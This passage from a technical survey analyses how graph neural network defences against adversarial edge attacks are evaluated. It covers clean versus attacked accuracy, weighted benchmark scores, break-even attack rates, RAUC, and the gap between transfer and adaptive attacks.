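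Other papers report clean accuracy in a separate table, sometimes in an appendix. Zhang and Zitnik, for example, use one to compare five GNNs on four clean graphs, with and without GNNGuard. A separate table has room for more models and graphs, and it shows directly whether a defence does harm when there is no attack. But before pairing a figure from it with an attacked accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper, the reader has to check that both refer to the same version of the graph, the same test nodes and the same defence settings.

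### Drops and gains

The drop, which is clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy, can hide a loss of clean accuracy, as in the earlier majority-vote example. The results of Aslan and colleagues on Squirrel, where Metattack changed 20% of the edges, are a more extreme case.

| Model | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.4 | 42.7 | 15.8 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 35.8 | 34.3 | 1.5 |
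| β-GNN | 53.9 | 44.1 | 9.9 |
| MLP | 33.7 | 33.8 | −0.1 |

The attack lowers Jaccard-GCN's accuracy by only a tenth as much as the GCN's, but Jaccard-GCN is less accurate both with and without the attack. Most edges in Squirrel join pages of different classes, so Jaccard-GCN probably removes much of the useful information when it deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. It is barely more accurate than the MLP. Aslan and colleagues report both accuracies, so readers can see this problem, but they could not if the paper reported only the drops.

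A gain compares two models under the same attack. Aslan and colleagues report gains of "up to 14.25%" for citation networks. The top figure matches their result on PubMed when Nettack changes five edges per target, where the defence raises the GCN's accuracy by 14.25 percentage points, from 68.87% to 83.12%. In the same row, the MLP, which doesn't use the graph, does better than the defended GCN, with an accuracy of 85.75%. The gain also depends on the GNN, and is 6.6 points when GPRGNN replaces the GCN.

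The choice of baseline matters even more when Aslan and colleagues compare their method, β-GNN, with other defences. They build β-GNN on GPRGNN but use a GCN as the undefended model. They also report results for GPRGNN on its own, so readers can separate the effect of the defence from the effect of changing the underlying model. The figures below are for Metattack with 20% of edges changed.

| Graph | GCN (%) | GPRGNN (%) | β-GNN on GPRGNN (%) | Gain over GCN (points) | Gain over GPRGNN (points) |
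|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.7 | 69.2 | 74.8 | 16.0 | 5.6 |
| PubMed | 77.2 | 86.7 | 86.8 | 9.6 | 0.1 |
| Chameleon | 51.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 8.8 | 0.7 |
| Squirrel | 42.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

On PubMed and Chameleon, nearly all of the apparent gain comes from using a different GNN. The defence itself adds more than a point only on Cora.

### Averages and weighted scores

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses public leaderboards to rank defences against many evasion attacks in the inductive setting. Neither the attacker nor the defender knows which method the other is using. The paper prints the leaderboard for a graph of 659,574 nodes, where the attacker may add new nodes and edges but may not change the existing ones.

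Each defence gets three scores. The first is its average accuracy, and the second is the average over the three attacks that harm it most. The third, which decides the ranking, is a weighted average. If $s_1$ is the defence's lowest accuracy, $s_2$ the second lowest and so on, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/j^2}$$

The benchmark scores attacks in the mirror-image way, giving the most weight to the models that resist them best.

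These scores include clean accuracy, because the leaderboard lists "no attack" as a sixth condition beside the five attacks. A recalculation confirms this. The next table shows the accuracy of GAT with layer normalisation on the test nodes with the fewest neighbours. GAT is a GNN that learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour, and layer normalisation rescales each node's features.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Weight in the average (%) | Weight in the weighted score (%) |
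|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 43.93 | 16.7 | 67.0 |
| SPEIT | 56.13 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| FGSM | 56.97 | 16.7 | 7.5 |
| PGD | 57.05 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| Random | 58.83 | 16.7 | 2.7 |
| No attack | 60.78 | 16.7 | 1.9 |

These give an average of 55.62 and a weighted score of 48.21, matching the published figures. Without the last row, the average would be 54.58. Clean accuracy has a sixth of the weight in the plain average but less than a fiftieth in the weighted score, which decides the ranking. If a defence raised its clean accuracy by five points and nothing else changed, its weighted score would rise by less than 0.1.

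A poor classifier still can't reach the top, since a model that does badly on the clean graph will usually do badly on attacked graphs too. But the score reveals little about the trade-off. On the full test set, adversarial training lowers GAT's clean accuracy by 0.09 points (from 68.02% to 67.93%) and raises its accuracy under TDGIA from 56.63% to 67.69%. That is a very good exchange, at least against these attacks, but it is visible only in the individual rows.

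The scores also depend on which attacks the list includes. Zheng and colleagues intend to add stronger attacks as they appear, and any new attack that becomes a defence's worst case receives two thirds of the weight in that defence's score. A score from 2021 therefore can't be compared with one computed from a longer list.

### Errors among nodes that the model had right

Ngo and colleagues, whose benchmark dates from May 2026, use a measure that leaves out clean accuracy by design. They select a set $V_T$ of target nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph, attack each one separately, and report the share that the model then gets wrong:

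$$\text{misclassification rate} = \frac{1}{|V_T|}\sum_{v \in V_T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde A_v, X)_v \ne y_v\big]$$

Here $\tilde A_v$ is the graph after the attack on node $v$.

The benchmark comprises 453,461 training runs, 354,501 to tune the models and 98,960 to measure the attacks. It uses six graphs (Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, Chameleon, Squirrel and OGB-arXiv) and seven attacks. Six of the attacks are published ones, and the seventh is a simple baseline devised by Ngo and colleagues that picks edges partly at random. They report eight defences in the abstract but nine in the main text, and their classification of defences also includes nine.

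For most graphs, Ngo and colleagues use five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They train the model three times on each split and attack 50 target nodes each time, so each misclassification rate covers 750 attacks. The targets are five groups of ten: the nodes with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, those the model classifies most confidently, those it classifies least confidently, and a random selection. The attacker may change between one and five edges per target.

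Ngo and colleagues report that when Nettack changes one edge per target on Cora, the misclassification rate is 29.6% for an undefended GCN and 6.8% for GNNGuard. Each model's targets are drawn from the nodes that it classified correctly. GNNGuard's lower rate may therefore be a clear success, but it does not show whether GNNGuard misclassified many more nodes than the GCN on the clean graph. The paper's tables list misclassification rates, running times and memory use, but no clean accuracy for the defended models. They must have had such figures, because they chose each model's settings by its validation accuracy on the clean graph.

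An MLP would get a perfect score on this measure in the evasion setting. GNNGuard behaved much like an MLP on Chameleon, where it deleted every edge and had a misclassification rate of zero against all seven attacks.

Without clean accuracy, it is hard to tell whether a low rate is good. The main text of the paper presents the lower rates on heterophilous graphs as a sign that defences work better there. The appendix describes the same change as a sharp deterioration for GRAND, one of the nine defences, whose average rate after one changed edge is 19.05% on homophilous graphs and 3.33% on heterophilous ones. Either description could be right, because a defence can have a low rate if it resists attacks while using the edges well or if it has stopped using the edges.

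### Recent claims and the results behind them

Aslan and colleagues say that their method improves robustness "without sacrificing clean data performance". Their tables contain 24 comparisons on clean data, covering three GNNs, four graphs and two sets of test nodes. Clean accuracy rose in 9 comparisons and fell in 15, with an average drop of 0.4 points across all 24. On Cora and PubMed it rose by an average of 0.4 points, so the claim is fair for those citation networks. On Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages, it fell by an average of 1.2 points.

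The largest losses were 3.4 points, for GAT on both Wikipedia networks. On Chameleon, the spread between runs was only about one point, so the loss there is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper acknowledges that the method brings no significant improvement on heterophilous graphs, but it also says that accuracy is at worst comparable to the baselines, and a loss of 3.4 points is too large to count as comparable.

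The same paper describes $\beta$ as a parameter that "balances model performance and robustness". However, $\beta$ balances a GNN against an MLP, and training fits it to the given graph. The gradient for $\beta$ contains the difference between the two models' predictions, so nodes on which they agree don't influence it. The procedure doesn't compare pairs of clean and attacked accuracy to find the best one. The paper tests two poisoning attacks on four graphs, with three undefended GNNs and four earlier defences as baselines. The graphs perturbed by Nettack came from earlier papers, so this attack wasn't designed to target the combined model.

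In their abstract, Wang and colleagues claim "significantly improved robustness", but in the introduction they describe the gains over SG-GSR, a strong existing defence, as consistent though "modest in absolute magnitude". Their design supports the more careful claim, because they test the same model with and without the artificial nodes. The gain therefore can't come from a better GNN, whereas much of β-GNN's gain did. Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a simple linear classifier and state that it guarantees nothing about the GNN they train.

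Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025) mainly claim in *KCES* that their edge filter "consistently enhances" robustness. About clean data, they say only that the filter preserves the graph's essential harmless structure. The method computes a complexity measure for the graph, which appears in an upper bound on a GNN's test error. It scores each edge by how much the measure changes when that edge is deleted, then removes a fixed share $\alpha$ of the edges, those with the largest changes.

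Two details of the method make the claim about harmless structure doubtful. The score is the absolute size of the change, so an edge whose removal makes the classes harder to learn can rank as high as one whose removal makes them easier. The number of deleted edges also doesn't depend on whether there was an attack. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the filter would remove 507 of the 5,069 edges in a common version of Cora, all of them genuine if the graph is clean. Jia and colleagues test the filter on five graphs, including a network of political blogs and the larger Flickr network. They use five kinds of poisoning, including Nettack, Metattack and random changes, and compare the filter with several robust GNNs and other defences.

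### What the tables leave out

A filter such as KCES gives a different pair of clean and attacked accuracies for each value of $\alpha$, and a table usually shows just one pair. Suppose one defence has a clean accuracy of 82% and an attacked accuracy of 60%, and another has 80% and 65%. At a stricter setting, the first might reach 80% and 67% and so be the better defence. A reader who sees only one pair for each defence can't tell.

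The way researchers choose that one setting can also favour clean accuracy. Ngo and colleagues tune every defence on the clean graph alone. For the defence GARNET, they choose between rebuilding the graph from its 50 strongest patterns and from its 500 strongest. Keeping fewer patterns might stop more attacks, but the selection rule doesn't take that into account.

Papers also rarely report how the undefended model would have done with the same amount of tuning. Ngo and colleagues at least publish the number of settings they tried, which was 2,187 for the GCN, 48 for GNNGuard, six for Jaccard-GCN and 4,374 for GRAND. Aslan and colleagues tuned the undefended GNNs on clean validation data, but ran the competing defences with settings suggested by a software library's developers.

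The MLP baseline is often missing. Zheng and colleagues list seven undefended models and Ngo and colleagues list four, but none of them is an MLP. Aslan and colleagues include one in their tables of attack budgets but not in their comparison of defences. After Metattack had changed 20% of the edges in Cora, the MLP had an accuracy of 63.3%, compared with 61.5% for SVD-GCN, 57.7% for RGCN and 57.1% for Pro-GNN. Three of the four earlier defences were therefore less accurate than a model that does not use the graph.

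Finally, nearly all published figures are averages over nodes. Zheng and colleagues also report accuracy for three groups of test nodes, sorted by number of neighbours, after excluding the 5% with the fewest and the 5% with the most. On their largest graph, TDGIA lowers the accuracy of an undefended GAT from 59.9% to 42.4% in the group with the fewest neighbours, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% in the group with the most. Accuracy over the full test set falls from 68.0% to 56.6%, which understates the loss in the first group and overstates it in the second.

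Even group averages don't identify the nodes that a defence causes a model to misclassify. If clean accuracy falls from 80% to 78%, then for every hundred nodes the defence may have made two correct predictions wrong, or it may have made ten wrong and corrected eight others. The difference would matter to someone whose account a model has wrongly flagged as fraudulent. Telling the two cases apart requires predictions for individual nodes, with and without the defence.

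## How should the two accuracies be read together?

A small drop in accuracy under attack is weak evidence for a defence unless the clean accuracy is also good. A classifier that gives every node the same label loses no accuracy under any attack that leaves the true labels alone, but on a graph with seven equally common classes it is right about only one node in seven. An MLP's accuracy doesn't drop under edge attacks either.

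GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon, and its misclassification rate stayed at zero as the attack budget grew. Ngo and colleagues describe this as a collapse of the defence, although zero is the best possible score on their measure. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, ignoring Chameleon's edges lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so GNNGuard probably lost a lot of clean accuracy despite its perfect score.

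To compare such rates, the reader has to convert them back into accuracies. If a model has clean accuracy $C$, and an attack flips a share $m$ of its correct predictions without correcting any errors, then its attacked accuracy is

$$A = C\,(1-m)$$

Suppose one model classifies 84% of nodes correctly and an attack flips 30% of those predictions, which leaves 58.8%. A second model classifies only 60% correctly, but the attack flips just 5% of those, which leaves 57%. The second model's misclassification rate, meaning the share of correct predictions flipped, is a sixth of the first's, but the second model is less accurate both with and without the attack. To match the first model's accuracy under attack, it would have to lose no more than 2% of its correct predictions.

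On Cora, Nettack changed one edge per target and flipped 6.8% of GNNGuard's correct predictions, compared with 29.6% of an undefended GCN's. By the same formula, GNNGuard is more accurate under attack if its clean accuracy is more than $0.704/0.932$, or about three quarters, of the GCN's. Zhang and Zitnik found that GNNGuard lost only 0.9 points of clean accuracy on Cora, so its lower flip rate is very likely a real gain against this attack. This check treats the targets as typical nodes, which is only roughly true.

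### Dominance and the break-even attack rate

One model dominates another if it is better on one of the two accuracies and no worse on the other. The 84% model dominates the 60% model, so the 60% model is never the better choice, however often attacks occur.

Dominance can show that a defence is unnecessary. Lee and Park tested several versions of a GCN on Cora against PRBCD, an attack that follows gradients over random blocks of possible edges. The budget was a quarter of the test nodes' edges. Self-training alone gave a clean accuracy of 82.5% and an attacked accuracy of 52.7%. When Lee and Park added adversarial training against the same kind of attack, both accuracies fell, to 80.3% and 51.7%. Self-training alone therefore dominates, although its one-point lead under attack is smaller than the spread between runs.

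Often neither model dominates, and the choice depends on how common attacks are. Let $p$ be the probability that an attacker has changed the graph in the way that the experiment simulates. Then

$$\text{expected accuracy} = (1-p)\,C + p\,A$$

Now compare a defence with an undefended model. Write $L$ for the clean loss, the amount by which the defence lowers clean accuracy, and $G$ for the attacked gain, the amount by which it raises attacked accuracy. The defence has the higher expected accuracy when $pG > (1-p)L$. The two models are equal at the break-even attack rate:

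$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

How often attacks must occur for a defence to be worth using depends only on the ratio of clean loss to gain. If the gain is nine times the loss, the defence is worth using when attacks occur more than 10% of the time. If the two are equal, attacks must occur more than half the time. The formula applies when both are positive. A defence with a gain and no clean loss dominates the undefended model, while one with a clean loss and no gain is never worth using by this measure.

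The accuracy of the filter in the earlier majority-vote example did not drop under attack. But the filter lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points and raised accuracy under attack by 15.9 points, so it breaks even only at an attack rate of 22%.

### Two defences that cost about two points

Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, proposes a filter that lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 points on CiteSeer. The method begins by training a GCN on the original graph and using the outputs of its hidden layer as positions for the nodes. It then builds a second graph that joins each node to its nearest neighbours in that space. Next, it looks for ways of assigning a number $x_v$ to every node $v$ so that the numbers differ a lot across the edges $E_X$ of the original graph but little across the edges $E_Y$ of the nearest-neighbour graph. In other words,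 it looks for large values of

$$\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in E_X}(x_u-x_v)^2}{\sum_{(u,v)\in E_Y}(x_u-x_v)^2}$$

The assignments with the largest ratios, each scaled by the square root of its ratio, form new coordinates. An edge's score is the squared distance between its two ends in these coordinates. Edges with high scores tend to be citations between papers that the trained GCN places far apart. Wang deletes the 20% of edges with the highest scores.

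The attack connects each test node that the GCN classifies correctly to the nearest node of a different class that it isn't already connected to, with distance measured in the GCN's hidden layer. Wang adds the same edges to the original and pruned graphs and doesn't retrain either model. The attack chooses these edges using the GCN trained on the original graph, so it is only a transfer attack on the pruned model. Each figure below is the model's best test accuracy at any point in training.

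| Hostile edges, as a share of the original edges | Original graph (%) | Pruned graph (%) | Effect of pruning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 66.2 | −2.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 | −1.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 | −1.1 |
| 15% | 66.2 | 66.3 | +0.1 |

At 5% and 10%, pruning gives lower accuracy than the original graph whether or not there is an attack. At 15%, pruning is ahead by 0.1 points under attack, which is one paper in a test set of 1,000. The break-even rate is $2.2/(2.2+0.1)$, or about 96%. Even someone certain of facing the strongest attack would gain almost nothing from pruning, because it lowers accuracy on the clean graph as much as that attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy.

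Wang nevertheless concludes that pruning "substantially improves robustness" with a modest loss of clean accuracy. This conclusion is based on the drop in accuracy under attack, which is 2.2 points for the original graph and close to zero for the pruned one. In the discussion, Wang writes that pruning "slightly reduces" clean accuracy, by 2.2 points, but calls the undefended model's drop of up to 2.2 points under attack "substantially larger".

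Wang also reports that the pruned graph does better under heavy attack. The four rows of the paper's table that support this, at budgets from 15% to 30%, all describe the same attack, because it can find only 678 edges that meet its conditions, about 14.9% of the original number. The published results are all for a GCN on CiteSeer, although the introduction lists three kinds of GNN and three citation networks.

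In Lee and Park's experiments on Cora, Soft-Median-GDC has a similar clean loss, 2.0 points, but a far larger gain under attack. Under PRBCD with a budget of 25%, it scores 60.0%, which is 13.1 points above a plain GCN's 46.9%. The defence therefore breaks even at an attack rate of about 13%. The attack targeted each model directly, which makes the gain more credible than one measured with transferred edges.

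The break-even rate is the attack rate above which Soft-Median-GDC is the better choice. It depends on the budget and on the undefended model, as the last two columns of the next table show.

| PRBCD budget | GCN (%) | Self-trained GCN (%) | Soft-Median-GDC (%) | Break-even against GCN | Break-even against self-trained GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.4 | 82.5 | 77.4 | | |
| 10% | 60.1 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 22% | 69% |
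| 25% | 46.9 | 52.7 | 60.0 | 13% | 41% |
| 50% | 29.3 | 37.2 | 48.2 | 10% | 32% |

Self-training improves the GCN in every row, which makes Soft-Median-GDC look much less attractive. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Soft-Median-GDC might also improve with self-training, which Lee and Park didn't test. The rates are also sensitive to small errors in the measured loss in clean accuracy. If the true loss against the plain GCN were one point instead of two, the 13% would become 7%, and if it were four points, 23%.

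A low break-even rate doesn't make one defence better than another. On PubMed, Lee and Park transferred attacks from an undefended GCN to three existing filters and their own defence, GPR-GAE. GPR-GAE is a neural network that learns to restore a graph after random edge changes, and it cleans the graph in several small steps before a GCN classifies the nodes.

| Model on PubMed | Clean (%) | Attacked, 25% budget (%) | Break-even against GCN |
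|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 75.1 | 37.1 | |
| Jaccard-GCN | 74.3 | 46.4 | 7.9% |
| SVD-GCN | 70.7 | 68.0 | 12.5% |
| GOOD-AT | 73.0 | 70.5 | 5.9% |
| GPR-GAE with GCN | 75.1 | 73.5 | 0% |

Jaccard-GCN breaks even at a lower attack rate than SVD-GCN because it loses so little clean accuracy, but its expected accuracy is lower than SVD-GCN's when attacks occur more than about 14% of the time. Jaccard-GCN is never the best of the first four models, even though none of the other three dominates it. Among those four, the plain GCN has the highest expected accuracy when the attack rate is below 5.9%, and GOOD-AT has the highest above that. GPR-GAE matches the GCN's clean accuracy and has the highest attacked accuracy, so on these figures it dominates all the others and the attack rate no longer affects the choice. However, the attacks were generated on a plain GCN, and stronger ones could raise any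 of these break-even rates.

### Many budgets in one number

An operator is unlikely to know the attacker's budget any better than the attack rate. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoid choosing a single budget by combining all of them into the relative area under the curve (RAUC). They begin with a curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against budget. At each budget $b$ they take the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks reached with that many changes or fewer, and they join these points with straight lines. RAUC is the area between this curve and the accuracy of an MLP:

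$$\text{RAUC}(c) = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

Here $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to the MLP's accuracy, $a_{\text{MLP}}$. Accuracy under a global attack keeps falling as the budget grows, so without this limit the area would depend on where the researchers stopped. Beyond $b_0$, a defender would get higher accuracy by discarding the graph and using the MLP.

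Mujkanovic and colleagues rescale the area so that an MLP scores 0% and a model with perfect accuracy scores 100%. A perfect model's accuracy never falls to the MLP's, so the 100% score has to be defined for a maximum attack budget, which they set at 15% of the graph's edges. A constant classifier gets no credit for its stability, because its accuracy normally starts below the MLP's.

RAUC also penalises a defence that gives up a lot of clean accuracy to become more stable. Suppose that an MLP has an accuracy of 60%. Model X starts at 84% and loses two points for every 1% of edges that the attacker changes, so it reaches the MLP's accuracy at a budget of 12%. Model Y starts at 70% and loses only half a point per 1%. With budgets up to 15%, a perfect model would have an area of $40 \times 15 = 600$, and the two scores are

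$$\text{X: } \frac{\tfrac12 \times 24 \times 12}{600} = 24\% \qquad \text{Y: } \frac{\tfrac12 \times (10 + 2.5) \times 15}{600} \approx 16\%$$

Over the whole range, X loses 30 points and Y loses 7.5, but X has the higher score because it starts 14 points higher. Y is more accurate once the budget exceeds 9.3%, so Y is still the better choice for someone who expects only heavy attacks.

The ranking depends on which attack budgets are assumed to matter. RAUC is proportional to a model's average lead over an MLP when every budget from zero to the maximum is equally likely, and the lead counts as zero wherever the model does worse than the MLP. This in effect assumes that the defender would notice a severe attack and switch to the MLP. An unchanged graph is a single point on the budget axis and has no weight of its own, so clean accuracy affects RAUC only by setting the starting height of the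 curve. In the example, X's average lead over Y is 3.4 points. If nine graphs in ten were clean and the tenth had a random budget, the lead would be 12.9 points.

An operator with some idea of the likely budgets could replace the equal weights with probabilities $p_b$ and compute the expected accuracy $\sum_b p_b\,c(b)$, including a budget of zero. Computing this sum requires the full accuracy curve, which an RAUC score doesn't include. The simpler formula with a single $p$ is the special case where the attacker either does nothing or uses one fixed budget.

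The MLP is a suitable floor only for global edge attacks. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues use the whole area under the curve, since nearly every target fails before the budget reaches twice its number of neighbours. An MLP is vulnerable to attacks on features, so for these they suggest label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges and ignores the features.

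### What expected accuracy leaves out

Nobody who deploys a classifier knows $p$ exactly, but the break-even rate makes an exact estimate unnecessary. To choose between a plain GCN and Soft-Median-GDC at the 25% budget, an operator only needs to know whether attacks occur more than 13% of the time. In many uses, attacks may be rarer than that. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, warns that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm.

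The same guidelines point out that an error on an ordinary input and an error that an attacker caused can have different costs. Suppose an error costs $k_c$ on a clean graph and $k_a$ on an attacked one. The break-even rate then becomes

$$p^* = \frac{k_c L}{k_c L + k_a G}$$

If an error under attack counts ten times as much as an ordinary one, Soft-Median-GDC matches the plain GCN when attacks occur 1.5% of the time, instead of 13% when the two errors count equally. If it counts a tenth as much, the rate rises to 60%. Even with the tenfold weight, Wang's pruning at the highest budget matches the original graph only when attacks occur 69% of the time. At the two lower budgets, no positive weights could justify pruning, because it is no more accurate than the original graph with or without an attack.

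The formula also uses the same $p$ for both models, although attackers may respond to a defence. With attacks on 10% of occasions, the plain GCN has an expected accuracy of 76.2% and Soft-Median-GDC has 75.7%, so the defence isn't worth the loss of clean accuracy. But if the defence discourages attackers and they attack only half as often, its expected accuracy rises to 76.5% and it becomes the better choice. Attackers might instead use a larger budget or look for a weakness in the defence, which would lower $A$.

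Liao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Value at Adversarial Risk*, build the attacker's response into the problem. They give each node $i$ a protection level $c_i$, such as stricter firewall rules for a device on a network, and changing an edge costs the attacker the sum of the levels at its two ends. The attacker picks the perturbed graph $\tilde A$ that does the most damage after subtracting the cost, within a cost budget. The defender sets the levels to make the attacker's best result as poor as possible:

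$$\min_{c}\;\max_{\tilde A}\;\; \mathcal L(\tilde A) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{changed}} (c_i + c_j)$$

$\mathcal L$ is the classifier's error, and $\lambda$ is how much the attacker cares about costs. On Cora, an evasion attack left a GCN with an accuracy of 74.6% when every node had equal protection and 79.5% when Liao and colleagues distributed the same total protection by their method. Accuracy without an attack was 81.1%. The protection doesn't alter the classifier or the clean graph, so it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. However, the operator has to spend on security measures, and comparing only the two accuracies would miss that expense.

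Finally, both accuracies count every node equally, but an attacker may care about only a few. Suppose a fraud detector checks 1,000 accounts, and criminals always attack the edges around ten of them. A defence corrects eight of the errors this causes but misclassifies 20 other accounts that the undefended model got right. Overall accuracy under attack is then 1.2 points lower with the defence than without it. The defence is still worthwhile if missing one of the criminals' accounts does more than 2.5 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

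The nodes that most need protection may also be the easiest to attack. For undefended models on Cora, Ngo and colleagues report an average misclassification rate of 88% among targets with one neighbour and 6% among targets with 14, under the three attacks they rank highest. They suggest that future defences should prioritise nodes with few neighbours. This difference depends on allowing the same number of edge changes against every target. When Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed more changes against targets with more neighbours, one change against a target with one neighbour succeeded about as often as five changes against a target with five. A defence's value for a node therefore depends on how many edges an attacker can change there, which an average over the test set can't show.

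## Does the attacked accuracy come from a strong enough test?

Unlike clean accuracy, attacked accuracy depends on how strong the attack is. If researchers use a weak attack, the break-even rate and the RAUC can both make a defence look better than it is.

With transfer attacks, this error favours the defence, because the undefended GCN faces an attack built for it while the defence faces one built for a different model. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the effect in tests of SVD-GCN on Cora-ML with both kinds of poisoning. The transferred attack is Metattack with a budget of 25% of the edges.

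| Cora-ML | Clean (%) | Transferred attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 83.9 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| SVD-GCN | 81.3 | 74.7 | 67.4 |
| Gain from SVD-GCN (points) | −2.6 | +14.7 | +2.6 |
| Break-even attack rate | | 15% | 50% |

The two attacks do roughly similar damage to the GCN. Against the transferred attack, SVD-GCN looks worth using if attacks occur more than 15% of the time. Against the adaptive attack, most of the gain disappears, and attacks would have to occur half the time for SVD-GCN to be worth using.

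### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) measured how much of the reported robustness of published defences is due to weak tests. They selected seven of the 49 defences in their survey, usually the most cited in each category, and fixed the selection before running any experiments. Four of the seven are Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC. The other three are ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph together with the classifier; GRAND, which makes many randomly altered copies of the node features and trains the classifier to give the same prediction on all of them; and RGCN, which represents each node by a probability distribution and gives uncertain features less weight. The selection does not include adversarial training.

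Mujkanovic and colleagues used Cora-ML and CiteSeer, with five random splits of each graph into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. They tested each defence against evasion and poisoning attacks, both global and local. Global attacks could change up to 15% of all edges, and local attacks could change up to twice as many edges as the target node had neighbours. Many defences did poorly with their designers' settings, so they first looked for settings that made each defence more robust at the same clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN in the same way.

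The non-adaptive global test takes the most damaging of several attacks on an ordinary GCN at each budget and applies it to the defence. This is probably a harder test than those in most papers on defences, which often transfer a single attack. The adaptive test uses attacks designed around each defence, with full knowledge of its parameters and data.

Adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The scores are areas under a curve (RAUC for global attacks), so the 40% is not a number of accuracy points. Under global attack, almost half of the defences were less robust than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about equally robust. SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy below 24% on Cora-ML when the attacker could change only 2% of the edges. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, though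 a smaller one than originally reported.

Results for seven defences on two small citation networks can't settle the question for all 49. But none of the seven was as robust as its designers had reported, and Mujkanovic and colleagues had no chance to pick defences that were easy to break. The true robustness of the seven may be even lower than measured.

### What an adaptive test requires

Many defences rely on one property, such as low similarity between the two nodes, to separate hostile edges from genuine ones. Their designers often found the property by studying a single attack, usually Nettack. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the property and avoids edges that have it, so the tester has to understand the defence before choosing an attack.

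The tester also has to make sure that the search works. Gradient-based attacks estimate how a slight change in an edge's weight would affect the model's errors. If a filter either keeps an edge or deletes it, a slight change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives the search no direction. The defence then looks robust even though harmful graphs exist. The same problem arose earlier with image classifiers. Mujkanovic and colleagues recall that seven of nine image defences in one study failed once attackers worked around such gradients. For graphs, they recommend replacing any component that causes this problem with a smoother one during the search, then measuring accuracy with the original defence.

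The attack's objective also affects how strong the test is. The standard training loss keeps growing as a wrong prediction becomes more confident, so an attack that maximises it can use its budget on nodes that the model already misclassifies. An objective closer to the number of errors avoids this. Finally, an attack with badly tuned settings makes the defence look stronger than it is.

Breaking a defence takes work, though less than one might expect. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first successful attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. They argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make a reasonable effort to break it.

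As an easier first check, they published the perturbed graphs from their attacks. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case. Passing proves much less, because when they tried every attack on every model, the one designed for that model did the most damage in 15 of 16 cases. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partially passed if the collection had left out the graphs designed to defeat it.

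### What a real attacker knows

Ngo and colleagues left fully adaptive attacks out of their 2026 benchmark because they wanted to test a practical situation in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. Their attacker trains a substitute model on the original training data and labels, then computes the attack on the substitute. They call full access to the model a strong and often unrealistic assumption.

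Under these rules, GNNGuard was the best defence on homophilous graphs. Across three citation networks and seven attacks, changing one edge per target flipped an average of 5.0% of GNNGuard's correct predictions under evasion and 5.9% under poisoning. Yet GNNGuard was not among the defences that kept a clear advantage in the adaptive tests of 2022. Four years later, Xue and colleagues similarly found that, under adaptive evasion, it was only 1.7 to 2.7 points more accurate than an undefended GCN on Cora, CiteSeer and Cora-ML.

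Both sets of results can be right. Ngo and colleagues have good evidence that GNNGuard protects a node from an attacker who prepares one of these seven attacks on a different model and changes a single edge, but their results don't rule out that a better-chosen edge would have worked. Mujkanovic and colleagues showed that a well-informed attacker can find harmful changes within the budget, but not how often real attackers would be that well informed.

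Mujkanovic and colleagues concede that transfer attacks matter for security, because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and its data. They prefer adaptive tests because a model that survives them probably has fewer weaknesses left to find. Operators could then avoid an arms race in which each new attack requires a new defence. Even a transfer attack may assume too much. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* points out that real attackers may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges, so the practical importance of robustness varies greatly between uses.

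Some of Ngo and colleagues' results suggest that transferred attacks are much weaker against defences. Their simple baseline attack, which picks edges partly at random, ranked last of seven against undefended models on homophilous graphs, but against defended models it did the most damage in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. If partly random changes often beat optimised ones, the optimisation probably targeted the wrong model. Attacks also transferred less well between undefended GNNs with different designs. PRBCD beat a simpler gradient attack when the substitute and the victim were both GCNs, but not when the victim was one of three other GNNs.

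Ngo and colleagues did make a partial check by running PRBCD both directly on the defended models and on a substitute, and they found only marginal differences. This is some evidence that knowledge of the defence adds little. However, an adaptive test requires more than running a standard attack on the defended model. If the defence blocks the gradients, the direct attack may do no better than the one transferred from the substitute, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that such an attack may be weak.

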